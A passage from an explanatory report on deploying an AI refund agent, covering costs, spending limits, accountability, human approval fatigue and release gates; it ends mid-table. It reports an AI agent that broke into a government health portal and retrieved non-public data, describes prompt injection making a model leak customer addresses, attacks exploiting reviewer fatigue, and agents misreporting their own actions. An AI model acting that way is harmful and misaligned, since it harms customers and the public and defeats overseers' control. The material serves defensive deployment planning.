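The retailer can't switch models as freely as the buyer in those studies, because its approval covers only one. Testing a new model on 200 cases, five times each, would cost about $1,740 at the 20-step price, excluding repeat injection tests and clerks' pay for checking the results. The studies also didn't measure price falls on refund work, and Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games. The memo should therefore use today's price and not rely on a fall. Even if the model were free, review and repair would cost $1.72 a case.

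### Planning for the expensive cases

The retailer can estimate its monthly bill from the average cost per case, but not how much a single case can cost. Suppose that, in its sandbox test, 55% of runs took 10 steps, 33% took 20, 11% took 40 and 1% took 80. The mean cost without caching would be $1.75, about the same as a 20-step run. But more than half the runs would cost $0.57, the 95th percentile would be $5.88, and the most expensive 1% would account for 12% of spending. The memo should give the mean, the 95th percentile and the highest cost in the test.

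The same case can also cost different amounts on different runs. Rabanser and colleagues include this in their consistency measures, because an agent whose costs vary tenfold on identical requests is hard to budget for. Their score is

resource consistency = exp(−CV)

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over resources such as money, time and calls to the model. A standard deviation half as large as the mean gives 0.61, and one equal to the mean gives 0.37. Combining time and money in one score hides which of them varies, so a budget holder will get more use from the percentiles.

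As with failures, repeated runs help show whether a high bill comes from the case or from chance. If one customer's dispute takes 80 steps in all five runs, the harness may be able to send similar cases to staff. If it takes 10 steps in four runs and 80 in the fifth, the agent probably got stuck.

### Stopping loops and cost attacks

An agent can get stuck repeating a failed action. If the payment system returns an error, the agent may keep retrying, with a longer history each time. Opus 5.5 accepts up to a million tokens in one call, so with the retailer's numbers, a loop could continue for about 660 steps before it reached that limit. Without caching, trying to issue a refund of perhaps $64 would then cost more than $1,300.

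A step limit prevents this. If the harness hands a case to a clerk after 40 steps, model calls cost at most $5.88 on an ordinary case. The clerk's work brings the total to about $12, less than the $21 an 80-step run would cost. The limit on tool calls that catches cases of over an hour can also serve as the step limit, provided it also counts model calls in which the agent uses no tool.

Limiting the number of steps doesn't limit how many tokens each one uses. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper comes to about 125,000 tokens. If a customer attached one and the harness sent it to the model at each of 20 steps, it would add $10 to the cost of the case, or about $1.10 with caching. An attacker could do this on purpose, and a thousand such emails in a night would cost the retailer nearly $12,000 without caching. The attack needs no hidden instructions, so it would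 work even against a model that resists every prompt injection.

The harness should therefore check several limits in code before each call. For example, Anthropic's web-fetching tool lets developers cap the number of tokens per page, and the retailer's engineers can build the same limit for attachments. The settings below are examples for an agent that normally spends about $550 a day.

| Limit | Setting | What happens when a case or account reaches it |
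|---|---|---|
| Steps per case | 40 | A clerk takes the case |
| Tokens per attachment | 10,000 | A clerk reads the attachment |
| Spending per case | $6 | A clerk takes the case |
| Cases per customer per day | 3 | Further emails wait for a clerk |
| Daily spending, alarm | $700 | The harness alerts the engineer on duty |
| Daily spending, cap | $1,100 | The agent stops and all new cases go to staff |

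The alarm should be set high enough that an ordinary day's spending doesn't trigger it. If the number of cases stays steady and costs vary as they did in the sandbox, daily spending should fall between $460 and $650 on about 95% of days. The retailer would need higher settings during holiday returns, and someone should approve those in advance so that nobody switches the alarm off in December.

The daily cap protects the budget, but an attacker who reaches it on purpose also shuts out honest customers. The limit on cases per customer makes that harder. Checking that the sender's account has a recent order before the first call to the model also helps, because rejecting an email in ordinary code costs almost nothing. The retailer also needs enough clerks on call to handle cases after the agent stops. The developer's rate limits won't replace these controls, since they apply to all of the retailer's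 requests regardless of how much each case costs.

Engineers also have to decide what happens to a case that reaches a limit halfway through. If the agent has paid the refund but not confirmed it, a clerk who sees only an unfinished case may pay again. The harness should confirm the refund from the payment ledger, without calling the model, and give the clerk a list of the actions already taken. Engineers can test this in the sandbox by setting the spending limit to a few cents, so that the agent reaches it at different points in a case.

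## Who answers for the agent, and when people should trust it

Nearly all of the agent's limits rely on a person to respond. A clerk takes over any case that reaches 40 steps, and an engineer answers the spending alarm at night. The memo's accountability entry names these people, and it should also record how well they do the job, because in recent experiments people approved many of the bad actions that agents proposed.

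### Four things the memo must name

The entry names who owns the outcome, who accepts the remaining risk, who can stop the agent, and what record would let an outsider reconstruct an action.

The owner of the outcome answers for whether customers get the right refunds. At the retailer this is the refunds manager, who would also answer for a clerk's mistakes. The risk owner accepts the risk that remains after the safeguards, such as false claims under $200. The risk owner should not be the refunds manager, because the agent saves that manager's department about $24,000 a month, which makes its risks easy to play down. The finance director is a better choice and has the authority to risk up to $17,000 a day.

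When several teams share an agent, each may assume that another is responsible. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divided the work on its report-writing agent. One use case owner is accountable for responsible use overall and for making sure that humans oversee the agent. Risk staff advise on controls, engineers build and monitor the system, and the people who use its drafts approve them.

Several people should be able to stop the refund agent at any hour without asking permission. Only the risk owner should be able to approve a restart, because a mistaken restart could cost thousands of dollars, while a mistaken stop gives the clerks about 13 extra cases an hour. The stop should also revoke the agent's access to the payment system, since a payment already in the queue can still go through after the model is paused. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the people who approve them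 are unreachable, so the agent should not send a refusal until a clerk has read it.

### Agent identities and logs

If the agent logs in with the refunds manager's account, the payment system will record the agent's refunds as the manager's. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular user. A central list of these identities helps staff find forgotten agents and withdraw their access. Separate credentials also let an engineer cut off the agent without locking out the manager.

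IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It acknowledges that current identity systems handle some agents badly, such as those that serve several users with different permissions or start other agents. The refund agent does neither, so ordinary credentials should be enough.

The harness has to produce the log, because the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built an approval system on this principle in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A separate recorder captures the agent's actual tool calls, with their arguments and effects, and never relies on the agent's description. IMDA similarly warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

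For a $64 refund, the log should contain the customer's email, the versions of the model, instructions and policy, every tool call and its result, and the outcome of each check in the harness. It should end with the entry in the payment ledger. If a clerk approved anything, the log should also show exactly what the clerk saw, since nobody can judge the approval fairly without it. The agent must not be able to edit these records. They contain customers' personal data, so the retailer should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

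The retailer can test the log by picking a payment at random and asking someone in finance to explain, using only the log, why it was made. If that person has to ask the engineer who built the agent, the log is incomplete.

### Late notification in the Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

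The agent was an internal OpenAI system that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. On June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

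OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

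There were three delays, each with a different cause. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and better monitoring of its agents might have shortened that delay. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to send the email. It may have spent that time checking what had happened, but it could have sent a preliminary warning on the first of those days and the details later. The government was responsible for the last nine days, though a call to a security officer would probably have been quicker than a message to a public inbox.

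The retailer could receive such a notice or have to send one. If its agent sends one customer's address to another, the retailer has to tell the customer whose address was sent, and perhaps a regulator. For people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Because the 72 hours start only when the company becomes aware, the deadline alone would not have shortened the first delay in the Medicare case.

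The retailer has to receive a warning if the vendor discovers a fault. It should give the vendor a phone number that someone answers at night, and the contract should require the vendor to send a first notice within a fixed time, even if the vendor is still investigating.

### What the law asks of a deployer

The best-known decision about a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia issued in 2024. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the lower bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares.

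The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal said the airline had suggested that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called a remarkable submission and rejected.

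The same reasoning could easily apply to the refund agent. Suppose the agent tells a customer to throw away a torn jacket because a refund is coming, and the retailer then refuses to pay. The customer has relied on the statement and no longer has the jacket to return. Negligence would depend partly on what the retailer did to make its agent accurate, so the memo could become evidence. It might help the retailer by showing that the agent was tested carefully, or hurt the retailer by showing that managers knew of a fault and released the agent anyway.

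The case has limited authority. In a note to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law scholar Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The case also concerns a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that pays refunds. If the refund agent pays $200 to someone who wasn't entitled to it, only the retailer is harmed, and the decision doesn't help it get the money back.

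The EU AI Act's main duties for deployers are in Article 26, which covers high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had moved the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

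Ordinary shop refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 26 probably wouldn't bind the retailer even after those dates. The article's duties are still a useful minimum for the accountability entry, and companies could easily neglect the requirement that overseers have real authority.

Singapore's framework applies to agents more directly. IMDA published version 1.5 on May 20, 2026 and updated it on June 5. Under the framework, the organizations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do, but it is guidance and creates no legal duties. Data protection regulators in France, the UK and Spain have also commented on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. The retailer should check their guidance if it has customers in those countries.

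### Dividing responsibility among developer, vendor and deployer

A retailer that buys an agent depends on at least two other companies: the developer that trains the model and the vendor that supplies the harness. IMDA's version of the chain also includes the platform that hosts the agent and the suppliers of its tools. A company that builds its own harness takes on the vendor's role as well as the deployer's.

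| Party | What it controls | What the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model updates, safeguards on its own service | Test results for the exact version, notice of changes and incidents |
| Agent vendor | The harness, its filters and its logs | Records of every tool call, separate credentials for the agent, a security contact |
| Retailer | Permissions, refund policy, limits and staff | Its own tests, a named owner and enough trained clerks |

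A single failure can involve the model developer, the harness vendor and the retailer. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model send a customer's address to a stranger. The developer can reply that it published the model's attack success rate. The vendor can reply that its harness offered a setting to lock the recipient, and the retailer that nobody told it the setting was off. *Moffatt* suggests that the customer may be able to recover from the retailer, but it doesn't settle whether the retailer can recover from its suppliers.

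Contracts can settle some of this in advance. IMDA recommends terms on security, performance and data protection, and advises a deployer to reconsider using the agent if gaps remain. A small retailer may have little power to change a large developer's standard terms, so its memo should assume that the retailer bears the whole loss unless a signed contract provides otherwise.

### How human approval fails

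Human approval usually means that the harness pauses before an action, shows a person the proposed action, and continues only if the person agrees. The register of actions relies on this approval for refusals and for messages outside the templates.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes several reasons why human checks get weaker. Approval fatigue sets in when people see prompt after prompt and stop reading them closely. Automation bias leads them to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents can work faster than people can review, and that the checks may be weak long before a failure reveals it.

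Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Anthropic's coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

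Anthropic used this study to justify replacing manual approval with its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to protect. Even so, the size of the gap is hard to dismiss. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts. Because most commands are safe, that rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review them. If 2% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. The difference in rejection rates is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of individual requests. People may pay more attention when they can see the whole job, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

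Hossain and colleagues tested whether the content of the approval prompt matters. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who can't see its history.

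| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's original limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a clerk would normally see, so people at work may be less alert than the volunteers were. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

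A clerk who checks a finished draft may miss a fault because the draft looks complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they didn't.

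These results weaken the retailer's assumption that clerks would catch most unjustified refusals. Nine of its 12 test failures were refusals of this kind, which would come to about 450 a month. If clerks caught only 39%, about 270 customers a month would still receive an unjustified refusal. Refund decisions may be easier to check than code, but the retailer has no evidence of that yet.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, concludes that human oversight is a control that also needs testing. The retailer should therefore test its clerks' checks, just as it tested the agent.

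### Evidence for the proposed remedies

The most common proposal is to ask for approval only when an action is consequential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In their own responses, Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core weakness.

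*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of decisions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 decisions, reliability falls to 60% by the 45th. At that capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, and 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying one bad request among many harmless ones.

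Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a measurement of real people. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that attention declines, though it doesn't establish how many prompts a clerk can handle. Reviewing only the actions that look serious is also risky, because a routine step can complete something forbidden, as Hossain and colleagues' invoice example shows. The harness therefore has to judge each action together with what came before it, so that it treats a third $150 refund on one order differently from the first.

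Another proposal is to seed the reviewer's queue with known errors. Anthropic found its 13.6% this way, so seeding clearly works as a measurement. It also makes the usual warning signs easier to interpret. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, since low rates and short times may signal rubber-stamping. A low override rate could also mean that the agent is good, and seeded errors help distinguish the two because the retailer knows the right answer.

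It is less certain whether seeding keeps people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 50% of hidden faults when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 9.1% (one of 11) when one correct task came in between. The second figure could easily be due to chance. Overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before one. If a known error sharpens attention, the effect may not last long enough to help with the next real mistake.

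Feedback may help more. Participants' success on hidden faults rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They had also had more practice by then, and the study can't separate the two effects. The retailer could show clerks each seeded error on the day they miss it, which costs little.

None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers. The decline during Anthropic's sessions is a reason to limit how long anyone reviews without stopping, but a short break might work as well as a new person. Rotation could do harm if the new reviewers know the policy less well. In the programming study, advanced programmers resolved 57% of hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The retailer should therefore choose reviewers for their knowledge of refunds.

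To reduce anchoring, the retailer can also have a clerk decide some cases before seeing the agent's answer. This takes the full 12 minutes per case, so it suits a small sample or the most disputed refusals.

### Trust that matches measured performance

Trust in an agent is reasonable when it matches the agent's measured results on that kind of case. Personal experience is a poor guide, because if the agent fails on 6% of cases, a clerk who checks 20 has a 29% chance of seeing no failures. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's data. New users let Anthropic's coding agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. Only a measured error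 rate can show whether that growth is justified.

The retailer can use its own error rates to decide which payments a person should check. A check is worth its cost when

c × q × L > r

where c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, q is the agent's error rate, L is the loss from one error and r is the cost of a check. The agent wrongly paid three of the 190 test cases, so q is about 1.6%. At the average refund of $45, even a perfect reviewer would save only 71 cents a case, less than the $1 cost of a two-minute check. A reviewer who catches 39% of errors becomes worthwhile at about $160, and one who catches 13.6% isn't worthwhile at any amount under the $200 cap.

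If a proper check takes seven minutes and costs $3.50, no small refund justifies one. Code therefore remains the main check on payments. The retailer could try two-minute checks on refunds between $160 and $200 during the pilot, then drop them if they catch too little. Three errors are too few for a reliable estimate of q, so the retailer also has to update it during the pilot. The formula doesn't work for leaked addresses, because the retailer can't put a price on the worst case.

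Clerks should see the agent's measured success rate for each kind of case, along with the test date and model version, so they can tell when the rate is outdated.

### The refund agent's accountability entry

The retailer's completed entry appears below. A real memo would also list a name, a phone number and a holiday deputy for each role.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner of the outcome | The refunds manager, for all refunds, refusals and messages the agent handles |
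| Risk owner | The finance director, who accepts the risk of false claims and wrong payments up to the daily limit, and of one customer's record leaking in a case |
| Authority to stop | The refunds manager, any shift supervisor or the engineer on duty. Stopping also revokes payment access. Only the finance director can approve a restart |
| Identity | The agent has its own credentials, registered to the refunds department. No member of staff shares a login with it |
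| Record | The harness logs each case from email to ledger, including what any approving clerk saw. Finance tries to reconstruct five random payments a month |
| Human review | Clerks read every refusal and non-standard reply, alongside the relevant policy clause and the customer's earlier refunds. Messages wait if no clerk is available |
| Test of human review | The harness adds 50 known errors a month to the clerks' queue and blocks them from reaching customers. Clerks must catch at least 80% |
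| Incidents inside the retailer | Whoever finds a suspected leak or a breached limit tells the refunds manager and privacy lead within an hour. The privacy lead decides whom to notify and sends a first notice before the investigation ends |
| Incidents at a supplier | The vendor calls the engineer on duty within 24 hours of discovering a fault that could affect the agent |
| Still open | The vendor has not agreed to the 24-hour notice or to cover losses from its own faults. Nobody has yet measured how many errors the clerks catch |

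If clerks catch 40 of the 50 seeded errors in the first month, they will just meet the 80% pass mark, and the 95% interval for their catch rate will be about 67% to 89%. If they catch 20, the refunds manager should stop using the agent's draft refusals and have clerks decide those cases themselves.

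## Putting the five findings into one memo and one recommendation

The retailer now has answers to all five of the memo's questions, though some are incomplete. The finance director has to make a single decision based on them, and the memo below recommends a limited release.

### The refund agent's memo

> To the finance director, from the refunds manager
>
> I recommend approving a limited release. The agent will handle emailed cases that a clerk would finish within an hour, pay refunds of up to $200, and reply only to the address on the customer's account. For the first month, a clerk will approve every refund before the agent pays it. This approval covers Claude Opus 5.5 in the harness we tested, for about 9,500 cases a month. The agent cannot change orders or payment details, and staff will keep handling all longer cases.

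| Question | Finding | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| How long a task can it carry through, and how dependably? | It completed 96% of cases under 15 minutes and 88% of cases from 15 to 60 minutes, against a pass mark of 85%. It got 85% of cases right in all five runs | 4, but the 88% is provisional (interval 76% to 94%) |
| Who can hijack it? | Anyone who can email us can try. None of 500 test attacks succeeded, but the true rate could be 0.6% per attempt, or 6% if similar attacks tend to fail together | 4 |
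| What do the test results prove? | They show how the agent handled 200 of our past cases in a sandbox. We have no results from live customers or the holiday season | 4 |
| What does a completed task cost? | $3.46, or $4.17 with wrong payments, against $6 for a clerk. Full review in the first month removes nearly all the saving | 4 for model use, 1 for review and repair times |
| Who answers for the outcome? | The refunds manager owns the outcome and the finance director owns the remaining risk. Nobody has measured how many of the agent's errors our clerks catch | Not yet tested |

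> Some risks remain. After the first month, we expect about 150 wrong payments a month, worth up to $30,000. Code cannot detect a false claim about a torn jacket. Clerks may miss some of the 450 unjustified refusals the agent drafts each month. One customer's record could leak if an attacker manipulates the model and a control also fails. The vendor has not agreed to cover losses from its own faults. Before release, someone who did not build the controls must confirm that the harness blocks a $201 refund, another customer's order and a reply to a new address. We will stop the agent if its model or tools change, if an injection succeeds, or if model spending reaches $1,100 in a day. The refunds manager signs for the outcome, the finance director for the remaining risk, and the privacy lead for customer data. The next review is after one month.

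On the retailer's evidence scale, grade 4 supports a live pilot with tight limits, but wider authority requires grade 5. The memo therefore can't recommend more than a pilot, even though the agent passed most of its tests.

If a proper check takes seven minutes, the month of full review raises the cost per case to $5.96, which uses up almost all of the $24,000 monthly saving. The retailer would mainly be paying for information, because preventing 150 wrong payments at the average refund of $45 would save only $6,750, too little to justify the review. By the end of the month, the retailer will know how long reviews and repairs take and how the agent does with live customers. About 2,500 cases will fall in the 15-to-60-minute band, enough to narrow the interval around an 88% success rate to between 87% and 89%.

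Reviewing a random half of the refunds would cost less and give nearly the same precision. But if the agent had a fault that did not show up in the sandbox, it could repeat the error in the unreviewed half. The finance director could reasonably choose the cheaper option.

### The decision rule

The recommendation follows from a rule with three steps:

1. Reject any design that breaks a hard limit, however much money it saves.
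2. Remove any type of case on which the agent misses its pass mark.
3. Choose the cheapest of the designs that remain.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a formal version of this rule. Their method, developed at the data company Scale AI, compares oversight policies, which determine when a person checks the agent's work. It selects the policy π that has

the lowest cost C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y and ρ(π) ≤ B

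where R is the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together, Y is the target, ρ is a measure of serious harm and B is the most harm the organization will accept. If no policy meets both conditions, the organization doesn't deploy the agent. The limit on harm is optional in their method, but the retailer needs it for leaked addresses.

Hard limits have a long history in industrial safety. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. People may accept a tolerable risk in return for a benefit, provided they keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. HSE keeps this upper limit because weighing costs against benefits does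 not set a maximum level of risk.

Suppose the retailer's agent can send replies to any address and receives 50 hostile emails a month. If 6% of those attacks succeed, they cause three leaks. At $5,000 in compensation per leak, the total is $15,000, which is less than the $24,000 saving. If the retailer considered only money, it would approve an agent that gives three customers' addresses to strangers every month.

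The customers at risk don't share in the saving either. HSE makes a similar distinction for deadly risks, suggesting a limit of one death in 1,000 a year for workers but one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The reason for protecting bystanders more strictly also applies to refunds, although those numbers don't.

HSE also warns that absolute limits can lead people to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. The retailer should therefore have only a few, and write them as controls that an engineer can test:

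- Code checks every route by which customer data can leave.
- Refunds go only to the account that paid for the order.
- The harness enforces the daily refund limit.
- Someone can stop the agent at any hour.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) sets a stricter test. It lists conditions that disqualify an agent regardless of its advantages, including irreversible actions and a fixed workflow that already does the job adequately. The refund agent fails this test because its payments are irreversible, though the $200 cap and daily limit are a reasonable response to that concern.

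The condition about fixed workflows is harder to assess. Most short refunds follow the same steps, so an ordinary program could handle them, using a language model only to read the email. That design would have fewer ways to fail. An agent is easier to justify for medium cases, where the next step depends on the customer's answers. If the pilot shows that the 7,000 short cases rarely depart from one sequence of steps, the retailer should move them to a fixed workflow.

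### Why one overall rating misleads

A busy decision-maker may ask for a single score. Suppose the retailer rates two designs on each finding, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One design lets the agent reply to any address and has no full review, while the other is the design in the memo.

| Finding | Replies to any address | Design in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Task length and reliability | 4 | 4 |
| Resistance to hijacking | 1 | 3 |
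| Test evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Cost | 5 | 2 |
| Accountability | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The design that lets customer data leak gets the higher average because it is cheap. Giving hijacking more weight only partly fixes this. If hijacking counts for 40% and the other four findings for 15% each, the memo's design scores 3.3 and the leaky design 2.95. But if the leaky design scored 5 on the other four findings, its average would rise to 3.4, again the higher of the two.

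It also doesn't make sense to add the scores. Going from 4 to 5 on cost might save a few cents a case, while going from 1 to 2 on hijacking might close off a way to steal an address. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) includes this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with grids that rate risks in ranked categories. Such grids can also place very different risks in the same category, rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and ignore uncertainty. Krisper recommends fully quantitative methods instead, which the retailer can use for payments and staff time but not for leaked addresses.

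There is no agreed way to combine risks when some are much easier to measure than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question even for the companies that build the most advanced models. It is better to keep the findings separate in the memo and explain how each one affected the decision.

### Why the gates come before the tests

A release gate is useful only if the retailer sets it before seeing the results. The agent completed 88% of medium cases. If the pass mark were still undecided, a manager who wanted to release the agent could propose 85%, and one who didn't could propose 90%. Both would sound reasonable, so the result wouldn't settle whether to release it. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* also argues that without a threshold set in advance, no result can show that the decision to use an agent was wrong.

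Repeated testing can also pass a bad agent. Suppose the agent's true success rate on medium cases is 80%. It needs 43 successes in 50 to reach the 85% pass mark, and it has about a 19% chance of doing so by luck. If engineers test five versions with the same 80% success rate, each on 50 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The retailer should decide how many attempts it will allow and report the failed ones in the memo.

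Chatrath and colleagues show how much a decision can depend on a separate final test. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The team chose each threshold using half the cases, fixed it, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval met the target.

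Across the range of targets, 46% of the chosen thresholds qualified when the team aimed only to meet the target on the first half, and 95% qualified when it aimed five percentage points higher. One model, GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% against a target of 76% but failed because its lower bound was 72.5%.

The agent's medium cases would fail this test too, which is another reason to keep a clerk's approval on every refund until the live results are available.

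*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar discipline to changes in an agent that is already running. The organization first declares the change and the decision rule, then compares the evidence with a maximum for harm and a minimum for success. The retailer needs both limits, because an agent that did nothing would meet the limit on harm by never making a wrong payment.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises basing acceptance criteria on the spread of results rather than a single run. For the refund agent, "no more than 150 wrong payments a month" is a workable criterion, unlike "handles the torn-jacket example correctly".

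### How the findings affect one another

A change that improves one finding can make another worse. Suppose, for example, that a higher reasoning setting doubles the cost of model use, adding $1.74 a case. Each percentage point of success saves 12 cents in repairs, or about 23 cents if the average loss from wrong payments falls in proportion. The setting would have to raise success by at least seven percentage points to pay for itself, but the agent fails on only about 6% of cases. If caching cuts the extra cost to 37 cents, an improvement of two points is enough. The engineers should therefore get caching to work before they pay for more reasoning, and they have to repeat the injection tests if they change the setting.

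More review reduces harm, but the amount a company needs depends on both the agent's accuracy and how well its stated confidence identifies its wrong answers. In the clinical test, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of audits correctly without help and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet the same 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

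Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians reviewing those cases would be right 90% of the time, but no clinicians reviewed them. They then calculated how low that accuracy could fall before each system stopped qualifying. Sonnet 5 would still qualify with reviewers who were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna needed 89%.

The retailer can do the same calculation for its own checks. If the finance director will accept only 50 wrong payments a month, clerks must catch 100 of the expected 150, or 67%. People in the approval experiments did much worse, and a longer queue could lower the clerks' catch rate further as the checks become routine.

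Removing a tool reduces both the agent's exposure and its usefulness. If the agent couldn't open attachments, attackers would lose one way in, but the agent couldn't see a photo of the torn jacket. If 30% of cases need a photo, 2,850 a month would go back to clerks and the retailer would lose about $7,200 of its saving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same pattern across organizations, where teams get an agent approved by restricting what it can do and then find that it suits only narrow, procedural work. That may be acceptable for refunds, because much of the work is already procedural.

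### Changing two assumptions

Earlier, the retailer changed one cost assumption at a time. In the next table, it changes both the review time and the failure rate. It also counts each wrong payment at the average refund of $45 and assumes that wrong payments double when failures double.

| Average review time | 6% of cases fail | 12% of cases fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $4.17 | $5.60 |
| 5 minutes | $5.67 | $7.10 |

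The agent still costs less than a $6 clerk if only one assumption is wrong, but not if both are. Both could easily be wrong together, since clerks who see more errors will probably take longer over each check. The retailer wouldn't learn of this from the pass mark, because an agent that fails on 12% of cases would still meet it.

The recommendation for a limited release holds in all four cases, because a clerk approves every refund during the first month and the retailer can end the pilot before committing to anything larger. If the actual figures are five minutes and 12%, the retailer shouldn't continue the pilot without changing the design. It could, for example, keep only the short cases if those turn out to be cheap to review.

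### What would widen the release

The first step after the pilot would be to stop reviewing every refund and rely on code for most of the checking, with the planned short checks on refunds above $160. The retailer should write the conditions for taking that step into the memo before the pilot starts.

| Measurement | Gate |
|---|---|
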